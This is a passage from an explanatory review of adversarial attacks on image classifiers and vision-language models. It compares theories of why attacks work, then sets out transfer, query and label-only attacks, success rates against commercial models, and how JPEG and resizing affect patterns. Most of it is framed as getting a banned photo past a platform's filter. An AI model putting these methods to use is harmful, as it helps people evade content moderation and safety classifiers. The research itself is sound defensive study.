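Real classifiers nevertheless became easier to fool as pictures got larger. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues shrank the same photos to four sizes, from 64 by 64 to 400 by 400 pixels, and trained separate networks on each size, 192 in all. They measured how much distortion an attacker needed to succeed on 90% of the photos a network had labelled correctly. For the most resistant network at each size, the required squared distortion fell by a factor of about 6 for food photos and more than 20 for AI-generated pictures. For the food photos, the distortion itself fell from about 4.5 brightness steps per pixel value to 1.9.

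The necessary change per value fell two- to fivefold as the pictures grew, which agrees with the direction of the linear argument but not with its simplest version. The largest pictures have 39 times as many values as the smallest, so the necessary change would have fallen 39-fold if the weights and the gap between scores had stayed the same. The networks apparently became less sensitive to each pixel, though not by enough to cancel the effect of having more of them. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues leave open whether the cause is the geometry of the data or the design of the networks.

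Salvatore and colleagues define a network's "perceptual manifold" for a class as the set of all inputs that the network assigns to that class with high confidence, usually above 90%. To sample the set for "cat", they start from random noise and follow the gradient until the network classifies the input as a cat with high confidence. They then estimate how many independent directions the samples vary in. For a standard CIFAR-10 network, the "cat" samples looked like noise to people, and the samples for a class varied in about 3,060 of 3,072 possible directions. Real photos of a class varied in about 10 to 20 directions, depending on the measure.

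A set that extends in nearly every direction comes close to every point. In a simplified model with 3,072 dimensions, Salvatore and colleagues calculate that the squared distance from a random picture to such a set falls from about 500 to about 50 as the set goes from few dimensions to all of them. The squared distance between two random pictures is 512. On this account, it is easy to make a network label a photo of a dog "cat" because the set of pictures it labels "cat" includes so much more than pictures of cats.

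In tests on 18 networks, the more robust a network was, the fewer dimensions its perceptual manifolds had. Even the most robust had about 250 dimensions. People could recognise samples, such as a horse or a deer, only from the lowest-dimensional classes in the best networks.

This is a correlation, and the sampling method may account for part of it. If a network is easy to fool, a tiny change is enough to turn noise into an image it confidently labels "cat", and the sample remains almost pure noise, which varies in every direction. The high dimension could then result from the vulnerability rather than cause it. One of Salvatore and colleagues' controls is consistent with this. They ran the test on CLIP, a model that matches pictures to text, and got more than 135,000 of 150,528 dimensions both for "a photo of a bedroom" and for a string of random letters.

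### Useful patterns that people can't see

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argued in *Adversarial Examples are not Bugs, they are Features* that attack patterns change real information that is in the picture but invisible to people, whereas the explanations so far treat adversarial examples as a kind of accident.

"Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" defines a feature as any function that turns a picture into a number, such as a measure of how furry something looks. For a picture x with label y = +1 or −1, a feature f is useful if it tends to agree with the label, so that the average of y·f(x) is clearly positive. It is robust if the average stays positive after an attacker has changed each picture in the most damaging way the size limit allows. A useful feature that fails this second test is non-robust. Ordinary training rewards only correct answers, so it does not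 favor an animal's ears over a faint texture that predicts the label equally well.

To test this, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set that looks wrongly labelled. For example, they added a small pattern to a photo of a dog that made a standard network answer "cat", then labelled the photo "cat", although a person would still see a dog. They did the same throughout the training set, trained a new network on these pictures alone, and tested it on ordinary, correctly labelled photos.

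The new network learned something useful from the patterns, which suggests they were not meaningless quirks of the first network. Trained with randomly chosen target labels, it correctly classified 63.3% of ordinary CIFAR-10 photos, where guessing would give 10%. On a simplified version of ImageNet, it got 87.9% right.

In a stricter version, the target depended on the original class. For example, all photos of dogs might be labeled "cat" and all photos of cats "bird". A network that learned from visible shapes would call a normal photo of a dog a "cat" and do worse than guessing. The new network still got 43.7% right on CIFAR-10 and 64.4% on the simplified ImageNet. It must have learned something from the patterns that also occurs in ordinary photos of the target class.

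Ilyas and colleagues also ran the reverse experiment. They took a network trained to resist attacks and rebuilt the training photos to keep mainly the features it relied on. A new network trained on these photos in the ordinary way became fairly robust, without training on any adversarial examples. Ordinary training normally produces fragile networks, so this result shows that the data matters.

The online journal Distill published several replies. In *Robust Feature Leakage*, Goh (2019) pointed out that an attack can also add faint traces of robust features to a picture. In the version with random targets, these traces could explain at least 23.5 percentage points of the 88% accuracy. The original team accepted this in *Discussion and Author Responses* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2019), but answered that the traces cannot be the full explanation, because in the stricter version the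 robust features point to the wrong label.

Wallace (2019), in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, got a similar effect without any attack patterns. He trained a network on unaltered photos whose labels were all wrong, and it still did well on a normal test set. Wallace sees the original result as a special case of learning from another model's errors. Engstrom and colleagues reply that errors can carry real information. If a model calls a horse on grass a "frog", a new model can learn that green backgrounds go with frogs, which is often true. In their view, the second model copies useful features from the first, as they had originally claimed.

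The most important limit on this explanation comes from *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too* (Nakkiran, 2019), which constructs adversarial examples that are only flaws of one classifier. These examples do not transfer to other models, and a new network trained on them learns nothing useful about ordinary photos. Engstrom and colleagues agree that such examples exist, and say they never meant to claim that features explain every adversarial example or that the dataset alone determines which features a network learns.

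Both kinds of attack pattern are therefore possible, but how common each is in practice remains unclear. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) makes the same distinction and notes that the feature theory does not directly address patterns that neither add nor remove non-robust features. The theory also explains little about what happens inside a network when a faint texture affects its answer more than a clearly visible dog does.

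### Features that share neurons

One proposed explanation is superposition. A network often has to represent more features than a layer has neurons. ResNet-18, a common image classifier, chooses among 1,000 labels using just 512 numbers. It can't give each label its own number, so it represents each one as a direction in the 512-dimensional space, and some of these directions overlap.

When the network reads off the strength of feature j, it gets

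aⱼ + Σ aᵢ (vⱼ·vᵢ)

where aⱼ is the true strength of the feature, the sum runs over all other features, and vⱼ·vᵢ measures how much two directions overlap. The sum is the interference. In an ordinary picture most features are absent, so the interference is small. But suppose that "violent" overlaps by −0.1 with each of 50 unrelated features. An attacker who raises each of these by 0.1 lowers the reading for "violent" by 50 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.5. This is the same adding-up as in the linear explanation, only with features inside the network in place of pixels.

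Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested the idea on toy networks trained to compress 100 features into 20 neurons and then recover them. These networks pack more features together, which increases superposition, when each feature is rarely present. Gorton and Lewis could therefore control superposition by changing how rare the features were. Vulnerability rose with superposition, apart from one dip at a particular arrangement of the features. Training the networks on adversarial examples also reduced superposition. Changing the features' rarity also changes the test data, which complicates the comparison, but Gorton and Lewis argue that this should have hidden the effect rather than produced it.

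Because the researchers could not control superposition in a real image classifier, they compared versions of ResNet-18 trained to withstand attacks of different strengths. Sparse autoencoders, which try to split a network's activity into separate features, worked better on the more robust versions. The researchers take this as a sign of less superposition. This evidence is indirect, because training against attacks may change other things that make the activity easier to split. In another test, a multi-step attack raised the number of active features in the last layer from 126 to 351. A one-step attack raised it only to 128, so a large increase in active features is not necessary for every attack.

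*Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2025) provides the cleanest evidence that overlap between a network's internal directions causes vulnerability to attack. It uses an artificial task whose correct answer can be recomputed after any change to the input, which shows whether an attack has fooled the network or really changed the answer. When a network had fewer internal dimensions than classes, attacks succeeded, and their patterns closely matched those predicted from the overlaps. When it had one dimension per class, the directions no longer overlapped, and 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial example.

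For image classifiers, the evidence is mostly correlational. Stevinson and colleagues narrowed the layer before the final scores and checked whether the overlaps between classes predicted an attack's side effects. For example, making the classifier label a truck "car" might also raise the score for "ship". On CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, the correlation was 0.89 when the layer had two dimensions and 0.16 when it had ten.

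The correlation of 0.89 is weaker evidence than it looks, because all ten of that network's scores depend on only two numbers, which leaves a successful attack few other ways to change them. That network also classified just 58.7% of ordinary photos correctly. Where the correlation is 0.16, interference in the last layer explains little. The correlation rose again in networks without a narrow layer when strong weight decay, a standard technique that keeps weights small, pushed them to use fewer dimensions. But *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, notes that these tests compare attacks with overlaps in the final layer and do not apply the theory to features recovered from earlier layers.

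Superposition can thus cause adversarial examples. Stevinson and colleagues write that it "suffices" but is not necessary. Gorton and Lewis think it may be the primary cause, but their experiments on real networks can't establish this.

### Do the same patterns work on people?

If attack patterns change real information in a picture, people might also respond to them a little. Elsayed and colleagues tested this in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (2018). They gave an ensemble of ten networks a first stage that imitates the blur of the human eye, then computed patterns that fooled the ensemble. Volunteers saw each picture for less than a tenth of a second, followed by a burst of random shapes to stop further processing. They then had to choose quickly between two labels, such as "cat" and "dog".

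People made more mistakes on the attacked pictures than on the originals. They also made more mistakes than when the experimenters added the same pattern upside down, so the pattern did more than make the picture harder to see. When the picture showed neither of the two options, people tended to choose the one the pattern was meant to suggest. However, the budget was 32/255, sixteen times that of the cat attack and large enough to notice on a screen.

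In *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (2023), Veerabadran and colleagues removed the time limit and used much weaker patterns. They showed people two versions of the same photo, altered towards different labels, and asked, for example, which looked more like a cat, even if the photo showed no cat. People unaffected by the patterns would choose each version half the time, but participants reliably chose the version that networks scored as more cat-like more than half the time, even with a budget of 2/255.

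People share this weakness only slightly. A pattern of this size can make a network nearly certain that a cat is guacamole, but it only makes people more likely to pick one of two almost identical pictures when they are forced to choose. Nobody in these experiments mistook an elephant for a clock after looking at it for a few seconds. The results do show that at least some attack patterns contain a trace of the target that human vision can pick up, which is hard to explain if every pattern depends on a quirk found in only one network.

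### Predictions that separate the explanations

Most of the evidence fits more than one explanation. For example, all of the explanations allow for patterns that work on several models, because models trained on similar data may share weights, non-robust features or overlaps. Better tests change one suspected cause and hold the others fixed.

Picture size may be part of the reason, since larger photos have been found easier to attack. That finding fits both the linear explanation, which is based on the number of inputs, and the feature explanation, which is based on the information in them, because a larger photo has more of both. Repeating each pixel in a block could help separate the two, since it adds inputs but no new information. Shafahi and colleagues tried this with handwritten digits, but Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues consider the result inconclusive because the digits are so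 simple. In their own data, the effect of size was strongest for telling AI image generators apart, a task that relies on faint cues. This is slight evidence for the feature explanation.

The feature and superposition accounts differ on what makes a feature fragile. Ilyas and colleagues treat fragility as a property of the data. Stevinson and colleagues think the same feature could be robust in one network and fragile in another, depending on what it overlaps with. Researchers could test this by reducing superposition in a real image classifier without changing its training photos or training it against attacks. If the classifier became much harder to fool, superposition would be a major cause in practice. If it stayed as fragile as before, the non-robust features in the photos would be the more likely cause. Gorton and Lewis say the main gap in their evidence is the lack of a method for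 reducing superposition in this way.

Salvatore and colleagues' account needs a similar experiment. They say that other training methods could directly reduce the dimension of a network's perceptual manifolds, but none of their 18 networks was trained that way. If a network trained that way resisted attacks, it would be much better evidence that high dimension makes networks vulnerable and isn't just a symptom of vulnerability.

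## How can an attacker fool a model that is hidden?

An uploader who can't inspect a social network's filter can attack it in two ways. In a transfer attack, the uploader computes a pattern on a surrogate model and uses it against the filter. In a query attack, the uploader submits many versions of the photo and uses the filter's results to work out which changes help.

### Does a pattern for one model work on another?

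Szegedy and colleagues tested the altered digits they had computed for each of their six classifiers on the other five, and the error rates varied widely. Patterns computed for one linear classifier made a second, trained on the same digits with a different setting, wrong 87.1% of the time. Patterns computed for the second made the first wrong 11.7% of the time, but the first already got 10% of the unaltered digits wrong.

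Transfer was also weak between two neural networks that differed only in width, with 100 and 200 neurons in each hidden layer. Patterns made to fool the smaller network caused the larger one to misclassify 6.6% of digits, and patterns made for the larger network caused the smaller one to misclassify 20.3%. Neither network made any mistakes on unaltered digits or on digits with random noise stronger than the patterns, so the patterns did transfer. An attacker relying on them would still usually have failed.

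One likely reason is that these were the smallest changes that fooled the original classifier, so they moved each digit only just past the boundary between two labels. If another classifier's boundary is slightly further away, the attack fails. Szegedy and colleagues also magnified the patterns, using two networks trained on separate halves of the data. At an average distortion of about 0.06, patterns made for the first network caused the second to misclassify 5.9% of digits. At 0.1, they caused it to misclassify 43%, while random noise of the same strength caused errors on less than 3%. A transfer attack therefore tends to need a larger, more visible pattern than a white-box attack.

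### Attacking several surrogates at once

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks*, moved from digits to photos. They used 100 ImageNet photos and five networks (GoogLeNet, VGG-16 and three versions of ResNet). Untargeted patterns computed on one network made another network mislabel 61% to 95% of the photos. But targeted patterns made the second network give the attacker's chosen label for at most 4% of photos. ImageNet has 999 wrong labels for every photo, so two networks can both be wrong but give different labels.

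Liu and colleagues then computed each targeted pattern on four networks together and tested it on the fifth. The attacker solves

minimise −log(α₁p₁ + α₂p₂ + α₃p₃ + α₄p₄) + λ · (size of the change)

where each p is the probability that one surrogate gives to the target label, the α's are weights that add up to one, and λ is the price of changing the picture. The fifth network now gave the target label for 11% to 46% of photos. The three ResNets had the highest rates, at 38%, 43% and 46%, and in each of those tests two of the four surrogates were also ResNets. The rate was 24% for VGG-16 and 11% for GoogLeNet, which had no close relatives among the surrogates. A hidden filter with an unfamiliar design is probably more like GoogLeNet.

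Using several surrogates helps because a pattern that exploits a quirk of one network does little to raise the probabilities from the other three. The search has to find changes that work on all four, and these are more likely to work on a fifth network.

Liu and colleagues also compared the networks' gradients and found them almost perpendicular to each other, which counts against Goodfellow and colleagues' idea that transfer happens because different models learn similar weights. But the boundaries around the correct label lined up well across networks, at least on the slices that Liu and colleagues plotted around one photo of a fish. "Almost perpendicular" can also be misleading with this many pixels. Two random directions in a space of 150,528 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.003, so a cosine of 0.03 would look like zero and still be ten times the overlap expected by chance.

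The patterns in these tests were large. The targeted attacks on four surrogates changed each pixel value by about 30 brightness steps on average, fifteen times the limit in the cat attack. With less than two steps, patterns still fooled the network they came from but did not transfer well to other networks.

The same altered photos worked on Clarifai, a commercial image labelling service whose model, training data and list of labels were unknown to Liu and colleagues. Of the photos altered towards a chosen label using four surrogate models, 76% got labels unrelated to the real content, and 18% got labels close to the target. For a pug altered towards "sea lion", the service returned "sea seal" and "ocean". With VGG-16 as the only surrogate, 57% got unrelated labels and 2% got labels close to the target. Liu and colleagues judged by eye which labels counted as close.

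### Matching embeddings instead of labels

A vision-language model answers in free text, so the attacker has no fixed list of labels to choose from. But most such models contain an image encoder, which turns the picture into an embedding before the language part processes it. The attacker can pick a target picture, such as a photo of a cake, and alter a photo of a dog until its embedding resembles the cake's. The usual measure of resemblance is the cosine similarity

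cos(a, b) = a·b / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

which is 1 if the two embeddings point in the same direction and 0 if they are perpendicular. The surrogates are public encoders, often versions of CLIP.

*A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) introduces M-Attack, which adds random cropping to this method. At each of 300 steps, the program cuts out a random piece of the dog photo covering at least half its area and enlarges it to full size. It does the same with the cake photo, compares the two pieces' embeddings in three CLIP models, and adjusts the dog photo's pixels slightly to make the embeddings more similar. Because the pieces keep changing, details of the cake have to appear all over the dog photo, particularly in the middle, where most of the pieces overlap.

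Without cropping, the altered photo and the target became even more similar according to the surrogates, but the attack mostly failed on the hidden models. The search had overfitted to those three encoders, finding changes that worked on few others. In *On Success and Simplicity*, Ren, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found a similar problem in attacks on open models that match pictures with captions. The standard method altered the caption, then the picture, then the caption again. Ren and colleagues dropped the last stage and took the picture into account when choosing which words to change or ignore. Transfer improved by 8% to 15% on one set of photos, in about a third of the computing time.

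Encoders also differ in which parts of a picture affect them most. In *Grounding-Driven Attack*, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026) divided pictures into patches and compared the most important fifth of the patches for different models. For a CLIP encoder and the open vision-language model LLaVA, the shared patches made up 11% of all the patches on either list, the same overlap as two random selections would have. When they instead chose the patches that best matched a written description of the picture, the overlap with LLaVA doubled to 22%. Their attack therefore focuses its changes on these patches.

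A hidden service is much easier to attack if it uses a public encoder. Zini, Addad and Kapusta (2026), in *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models*, attacked four open models using only their encoders, which made up 1.6% to 18% of each model. With a budget of 0.05, or about 13 brightness steps, the description no longer matched the original picture in at least 93% of cases for every model. Making the description match a chosen picture succeeded less often, from 2% of cases for Phi-3.5-Vision to 41% for Granite-Vision. Zini and colleagues did not test a hidden service, but their method would apply to one built around a public encoder.

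### Learning from the hidden model's answers

Some services return a score with each label, and an attacker can use the scores to estimate the gradient. Take the four-pixel classifier from earlier, and suppose that the attacker doesn't know its weights. The picture (0.6, 0.4, 0.5, 0.5) gets a score of 0.08. The attacker raises the first pixel to 0.61 and gets 0.085, then lowers it to 0.59 and gets 0.075. The estimated slope is

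(0.085 − 0.075) / (0.61 − 0.59) = 0.5

which is exactly the hidden weight. This is the method of finite differences. Six more queries give the slopes for the other three pixels, and the attacker can then run projected gradient descent as if the model were open. For a neural network, the estimates are only approximate.

The cat photo has 268,203 numbers, so estimating one gradient this way would take 536,406 queries, and a hundred rounds would take almost 54 million. An attacker can use fewer queries by changing all the pixels at once in a random direction. In the four-pixel example, the attacker could raise the first two pixels by 0.01 and lower the other two, then do the opposite. The scores are 0.084 and 0.076, so moving in the second direction lowers the score. This takes two queries however many pixels there are, but it lowers the score by only 0.004, while the best changes of the same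 size lower it by 0.014. With a real photo, the attacker has to average many random directions to get a useful estimate. Square Attack, from the AutoAttack suite, tries random changes and keeps the ones that help, without estimating the gradient.

A service can make the slope harder to estimate by rounding its scores. If the four-pixel classifier gave scores to only one decimal place, the attacker would get 0.1 for both versions of the first pixel and estimate a slope of zero. Larger changes to the pixel would still change the rounded score, but they make the estimate less accurate for a neural network.

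If the service returns only a label, the attacker can start from a picture that already has the wanted label and move it towards the original. Suppose the service labels the picture (0.2, 0.6, 0.4, 0.8) "harmless". The attacker mixes it with the original "violent" picture. The mix is labelled "harmless" when the harmless picture makes up a half or a quarter of it, but "violent" when it makes up an eighth. Two more queries place the boundary between 19% and 22%. The 22% mix is still labelled "harmless", and no pixel in it differs from the original by more than 0.09, compared with the 0.06 that the white-box attack needed.

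To get closer to the original, the attacker makes small random changes to the mix and records which ones flip the label. Subtracting the average of the changes that flip the label from the average of those that keep it "harmless" gives a direction that points roughly away from the boundary. The attacker takes a step in that direction, moves towards the original again until the label is about to change, and repeats. Because each query shows only whether the label flipped, this attack usually needs many more queries than one that uses scores.

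These methods work better against a paid labelling service than against a social network, where an uploader may learn only whether the photo appeared, perhaps after a delay. Thousands of near-identical uploads of a banned photo could also easily get the account closed.

An attacker can instead use the queries to build a better surrogate. Liu and colleagues recount that Papernot and colleagues sent artificial pictures to services hosted by Amazon, Google and MetaMind, trained their own model on the labels the services returned, and used that model to compute patterns that also worked on the services. The attacker can then use the same surrogate for any number of photos.

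Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy (2026), in *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?*, queried the hidden model to decide where to change each picture. They covered 40 parts of the picture one at a time, asked the model three questions about each version, and concentrated the pattern where the answers changed most. This took 121 queries per picture, including one about the uncovered picture. They computed the pattern using gradients from eight public encoders. The attack succeeded on 97% of pictures for GPT-5, 85% for Gemini 3.5 Flash and 70% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. When they queried an open model instead of the hidden one, the rates were 93%, 81% and 64%. With only 100 pictures per model, differences of four to six points could be due to chance, so it's unclear whether querying the hidden model helped.

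### How often do attacks on commercial models succeed?

In March 2025, Li and colleagues reported that M-Attack succeeded on 95% of pictures against GPT-4.5 and GPT-4o, and on 94% against OpenAI's reasoning model o1. No pixel value changed by more than 16/255, eight times the limit in the cat attack. With a limit of 8/255, the success rate against GPT-4o was 82%, and with a limit of 4/255 it was 26%.

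To decide whether an attack succeeded, Li and colleagues had the hidden model describe both the altered picture and the target picture. GPT-4o then rated the similarity of the two descriptions from 0 to 1, and anything above 0.3 counted as a success. Their instructions to GPT-4o define a score between 0.3 and 0.5 as "same general theme but different descriptions", and the descriptions must have the same subject only for scores of 0.5 or higher. So if the target picture showed a kid eating cake, the attack could count as a success even if the model described some other party scene.

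The 95% rate comes from 100 pictures, and it fell to 86.8% when Li and colleagues used 1,000. Every test in the table uses a budget of 16/255 and GPT-4o as the judge.

| Test | Hidden model | Pictures | Similarity needed | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | GPT-4o | 100 | 0.3 | 95% |
| Li and colleagues | GPT-4o | 1,000 | 0.3 | 86.8% |
| Li and colleagues | GPT-4o | 1,000 | 0.5 | 61.4% |
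| Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy | GPT-5 | 100 | 0.3 | 97% |
| Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy | GPT-5 | 100 | 0.5 | 69% |
| Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy | GPT-5 | 100 | 0.8 | 28% |

Some evidence supports the looser threshold of 0.3. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy had three people check 300 answers without knowing the judge's decisions, and the majority agreed with the 0.3 threshold in 93.7% of cases. But a high rate at 0.3 mostly shows that the model's answer moved towards the target. Li and colleagues also gave each target picture a few keywords, and GPT-4o's description matched all of them for only 13% of the altered pictures.

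*Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (Jia, Qin and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that matches groups of patches as well as whole pictures, uses five surrogates, and keeps changing the brightness and colour of the picture during the search. In August 2026 the team tested it on five recent models, using 1,000 pairs of pictures for each model and the stricter threshold of 0.5, again with a budget of 16/255 and GPT-4o as the judge. The attack succeeded on an average of 66.7% of pairs: 55.7% for GPT-5.6 Luna, 59.6% for GPT-5.6 Terra, 61.4% for GPT-5.6 Sol, 75.6% for Claude Opus 5 and 81.2% for Gemini 3.7 Flash.

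That average is lower than Li and colleagues' headline figure, but it is probably the stronger result because its criterion is stricter and its sample is ten times larger. On six slightly older models, Jia and colleagues' attack averaged 85.5% with 100 pairs but 75.0% with 1,000, which shows how much a small sample can overstate an attack's success. They had also chosen some of the attack's settings based on results from 100 pairs, which may have raised the 85.5% figure.

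All of these attacks are targeted, but someone who wants to get a photo past a filter only needs the model to stop recognizing what it shows. Zhang and colleagues counted an attack as successful if the model's description no longer fitted the original picture. Their success rate was 80.0% against GPT-4o, 66.8% against Gemini 2.0 Flash and 81.7% against GPT-5.4.

The attack's stated budget of 8/255 is an average over the picture. Every pixel gets a fifth of it, and the rest goes to the patches that match the description. If those patches filled a quarter of the picture, each pixel in them could change by up to about 27 brightness steps. Three older attacks, also run on three surrogates, still succeeded against GPT-5.4 on 53% to 64% of pictures.

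### Which models resist better?

In Li and colleagues' tests, Anthropic's models were much harder to fool than OpenAI's. M-Attack succeeded on 29% of pictures against Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 37% against Claude 3.7 Sonnet. With 1,000 pictures and a threshold of 0.5, the rate for Claude 3.5 Sonnet was 5.5%.

This resistance may partly reflect the attacker's choice of surrogates rather than the model's robustness. When Li and colleagues removed one of their three CLIP models, the success rate for Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell from 26% to 3%, while the rate for GPT-4o barely changed. Removing a different one reduced the rate for GPT-4o from 95% to 66%.

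Later tests of M-Attack give different success rates for Claude. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy report 9% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 with the looser threshold, while Jia and colleagues report 42.5% with the stricter one. Jia and colleagues ran M-Attack with their own five surrogates, which could explain some of the gap. At budgets of 4/255 and 8/255, Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy also report success rates of 26% and 82% for GPT-5 and 11% and 46% for Gemini 3.5 Flash. These four figures are identical to those Li and colleagues had reported earlier for a different attack on GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0. The match is unlikely to be a coincidence, so Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy's results should be checked.

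Reasoning before answering doesn't seem to protect a model much. In Li and colleagues' tests, attacks on Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded 35% of the time with extended reasoning and 37% without. They suggest that the model reasons only in text and uses the same image encoder either way, so its reasoning starts from the same incorrect encoding of the picture.

Newer models from OpenAI and Anthropic resist these attacks somewhat better than older ones. The success rate of Jia and colleagues' attack fell from 69.6% on GPT-5.5 to between 56% and 61% on the three GPT-5.6 models, and from 82.2% on Claude Opus 4.8 to 75.6% on Claude Opus 5. On Google's Flash models it rose slightly, from 77.6% on Gemini 3.5 Flash to 81.2% on Gemini 3.7 Flash. Two other attacks that Jia and colleagues ran on the same models showed the same pattern.

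Attacks have improved faster than models. Jia and colleagues found that M-Attack succeeded on an average of 34.8% of pairs across the first six models they tested, less than half the rate of their own attack. A low success rate for an old attack is therefore weak evidence that a model is robust.

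## Does an attack pattern survive being uploaded?

An attack pattern is a long list of small, exact numbers, and most social networks change the numbers in a photo when someone uploads it. *Pay Less Attention to Deceptive Artifacts* (Li, Tao and colleagues, 2025) describes four typical stages, based largely on an earlier study of Facebook. The platform first converts the file to pixel values and limits them to the range 0 to 255. It then shrinks the photo if it is over a certain size, applies filters to improve its appearance, and compresses the result as a JPEG.

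*Quality-Aware Calibration for AI-Generated Image Detection in the Wild* (2026) notes that platforms do not disclose these operations. Researchers therefore upload pictures, download them and compare the two versions. They can easily read the JPEG settings from the downloaded file, but the enhancement filters are much harder to work out because they adapt to each picture.

### Measurements on named platforms

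A JPEG file's quality factor runs from 1 (worst) to 100 (best). *Image Manipulation Specifications on Social Networking Services for Encryption-then-Compression Systems* (Chuman, Iida and colleagues, 2018) measures this factor on five platforms. *Generating Robust Adversarial Examples against Online Social Networks (OSNs)* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) measures it on Facebook and the Chinese services WeChat and QQ, using pictures that already carried attack patterns. Dell'Anna, Montibeller and Boato (2025) ran the largest test in *TrueFake*, sending 60,000 real and AI-generated pictures through each of three platforms.

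| Platform | Measured by | JPEG quality | Which pictures the platform shrinks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | Chuman and colleagues, 2018 | 71–85 | Over 2048 × 2048 pixels, or 960 × 960 in a low-quality mode |
| Facebook | Liu and colleagues, 2023 | Mostly 92 | Not tested |
| Facebook | Dell'Anna and colleagues, 2025 | 61–92 | Wider than 720 pixels |
| Twitter | Chuman and colleagues, 2018 | 85 | Over 4096 × 4096 pixels or 3 MB |
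| X (formerly Twitter) | Dell'Anna and colleagues, 2025 | 87 | Wider than 1,200 pixels |
| Telegram | Dell'Anna and colleagues, 2025 | 85 | Taller than 800 pixels |
| WeChat | Liu and colleagues, 2023 | 58 | Not tested |
| QQ | Liu and colleagues, 2023 | 85 | Not tested |

Facebook chooses the quality separately for each picture, which explains part of the spread. *Robust image steganography against lossy JPEG compression based on embedding domain selection* (2023), a paper on hiding messages in photos, reports a quality of 71 for small pictures that were already compressed, and calls Facebook's encoder "constantly evolving". Dell'Anna and colleagues uploaded through the platforms' programming interfaces, which may also have affected the results, so the differences from 2018 may not all be changes over time.

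Platforms leave the pixels of some uploaded pictures unchanged, so an attack pattern in them reaches other users exactly as the attacker made it. In 2025, X neither shrank nor compressed pictures of up to 768 by 768 pixels. In 2018, Flickr and Google+ changed only the data attached to a picture, such as its header, and Twitter did the same for files that were already heavily compressed.

When the platforms did process a picture, they changed it by more than many attack patterns do. Dell'Anna and colleagues report an average squared error of 9.3 on X, 15.5 on Telegram and 17.6 on Facebook, or a typical change of three to four brightness steps per pixel value. Athalye's cat attack changed no value by more than two steps. But much of a pattern's effect could remain if the platforms' changes mostly cancel out, as random noise does. Whether the effect remains depends mostly on how JPEG treats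 different kinds of pattern.

These measurements also may not apply to the platform's own classifier. They use the downloaded picture, which is the version other users receive. The classifier may run on that version or on the original upload, and outsiders usually can't tell which.

### How JPEG rounds a pattern away

JPEG first separates a picture's brightness from its colour. It usually stores the colour at half the resolution in each direction, which removes most of any pattern that alternates between colours from one pixel to the next. JPEG then cuts the picture into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels and converts each block's 64 brightness values into 64 numbers called frequency coefficients. One coefficient gives the block's overall brightness, and the others give the strength of wave patterns, from a gentle slope across the block to a fine checkerboard.

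Up to this point, the brightness values can be recovered almost exactly. The main loss comes next, when JPEG divides each coefficient by a fixed step and rounds the result to a whole number. To display the picture, a program multiplies that whole number by the same step.

Suppose a coefficient is 32 and the step is 16. The file stores 32/16 = 2, and the program gets back 2 × 16 = 32. If an attack pattern adds 5, the coefficient is 37. Then 37/16 is about 2.3, which rounds to 2, so the program gets 32 again and the compression has erased the change. If the pattern adds 9, the coefficient is 41, and 41/16 is about 2.6, which rounds to 3. The program gets 3 × 16 = 48, so the compression has turned a change of 9 into a change of 16.

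The effect also depends on the starting value. A coefficient of 38 also comes back as 32, but adding 5 makes it 43, which comes back as 48. So compression erases some small changes and enlarges others, and the changes that remain may no longer combine to change the classifier's score.

Fine detail loses the most accuracy because JPEG rounds it in larger steps. This saves space, and people barely notice the errors. *X-pire!* (2011) reproduces the steps that Facebook used for brightness at the time. The step was 5 for a block's overall brightness, 3 or 4 for the next coarsest waves, and 30 for the finest checkerboard.

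With these steps, two patterns of the same size can meet opposite fates. Take a plain mid-grey block, whose coefficients are all zero, and a budget of 2/255:

- One pattern makes all 64 pixels two steps brighter. This adds 16 to the coefficient for overall brightness. 16/5 is 3.2, which rounds to 3 and comes back as 15, so the block is still almost two steps brighter.
- The other makes alternate pixels two steps brighter and two steps darker, like a chessboard. Its largest effect is to add about 13 to the finest coefficient. 13/30 is about 0.4, which rounds to zero. Its effects on the other coefficients are smaller and also round to zero, so the pattern disappears completely.

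Shrinking the picture has a similar effect. If the platform halves the width and height by averaging each square of four pixels, the chessboard cancels out and the even brightening remains. Real photos vary more than a grey block, but most of their fine-detail coefficients are also close to zero, so a small addition usually rounds back to zero.

All this assumes that compression comes after the attack. *Compression as an Adversarial Amplifier Through Decision Space Reduction* (2026) instead added patterns to pictures that were already compressed. Classifiers then got fewer pictures right than under ordinary attacks with similar distortion.

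### Optimising across many distortions

An attacker can prepare for distortions by including them in the search. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, introduced the standard method, expectation over transformation. An ordinary attack raises the probability of the target label for one exact picture x′. This one raises the average over many distorted versions of it:

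maximise E[ log P(target label | t(x′)) ] such that E[ distance between t(x′) and t(x) ] < ε

Here t is a distortion drawn at random from a range the attacker chooses, and E is the average over all such draws. The second condition limits the difference between the altered picture and the original x after both have gone through the same distortion, because that is how a viewer or classifier will see them.

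In each round, the program picks some distortions at random, such as a 20-degree turn with slightly dimmer light. For each distortion, it calculates how changing each original pixel would affect the score, then adjusts the pixels using the average of those effects. Brown and colleagues' toaster patch relies on the same kind of averaging, which rules out changes that work only in one exact position.

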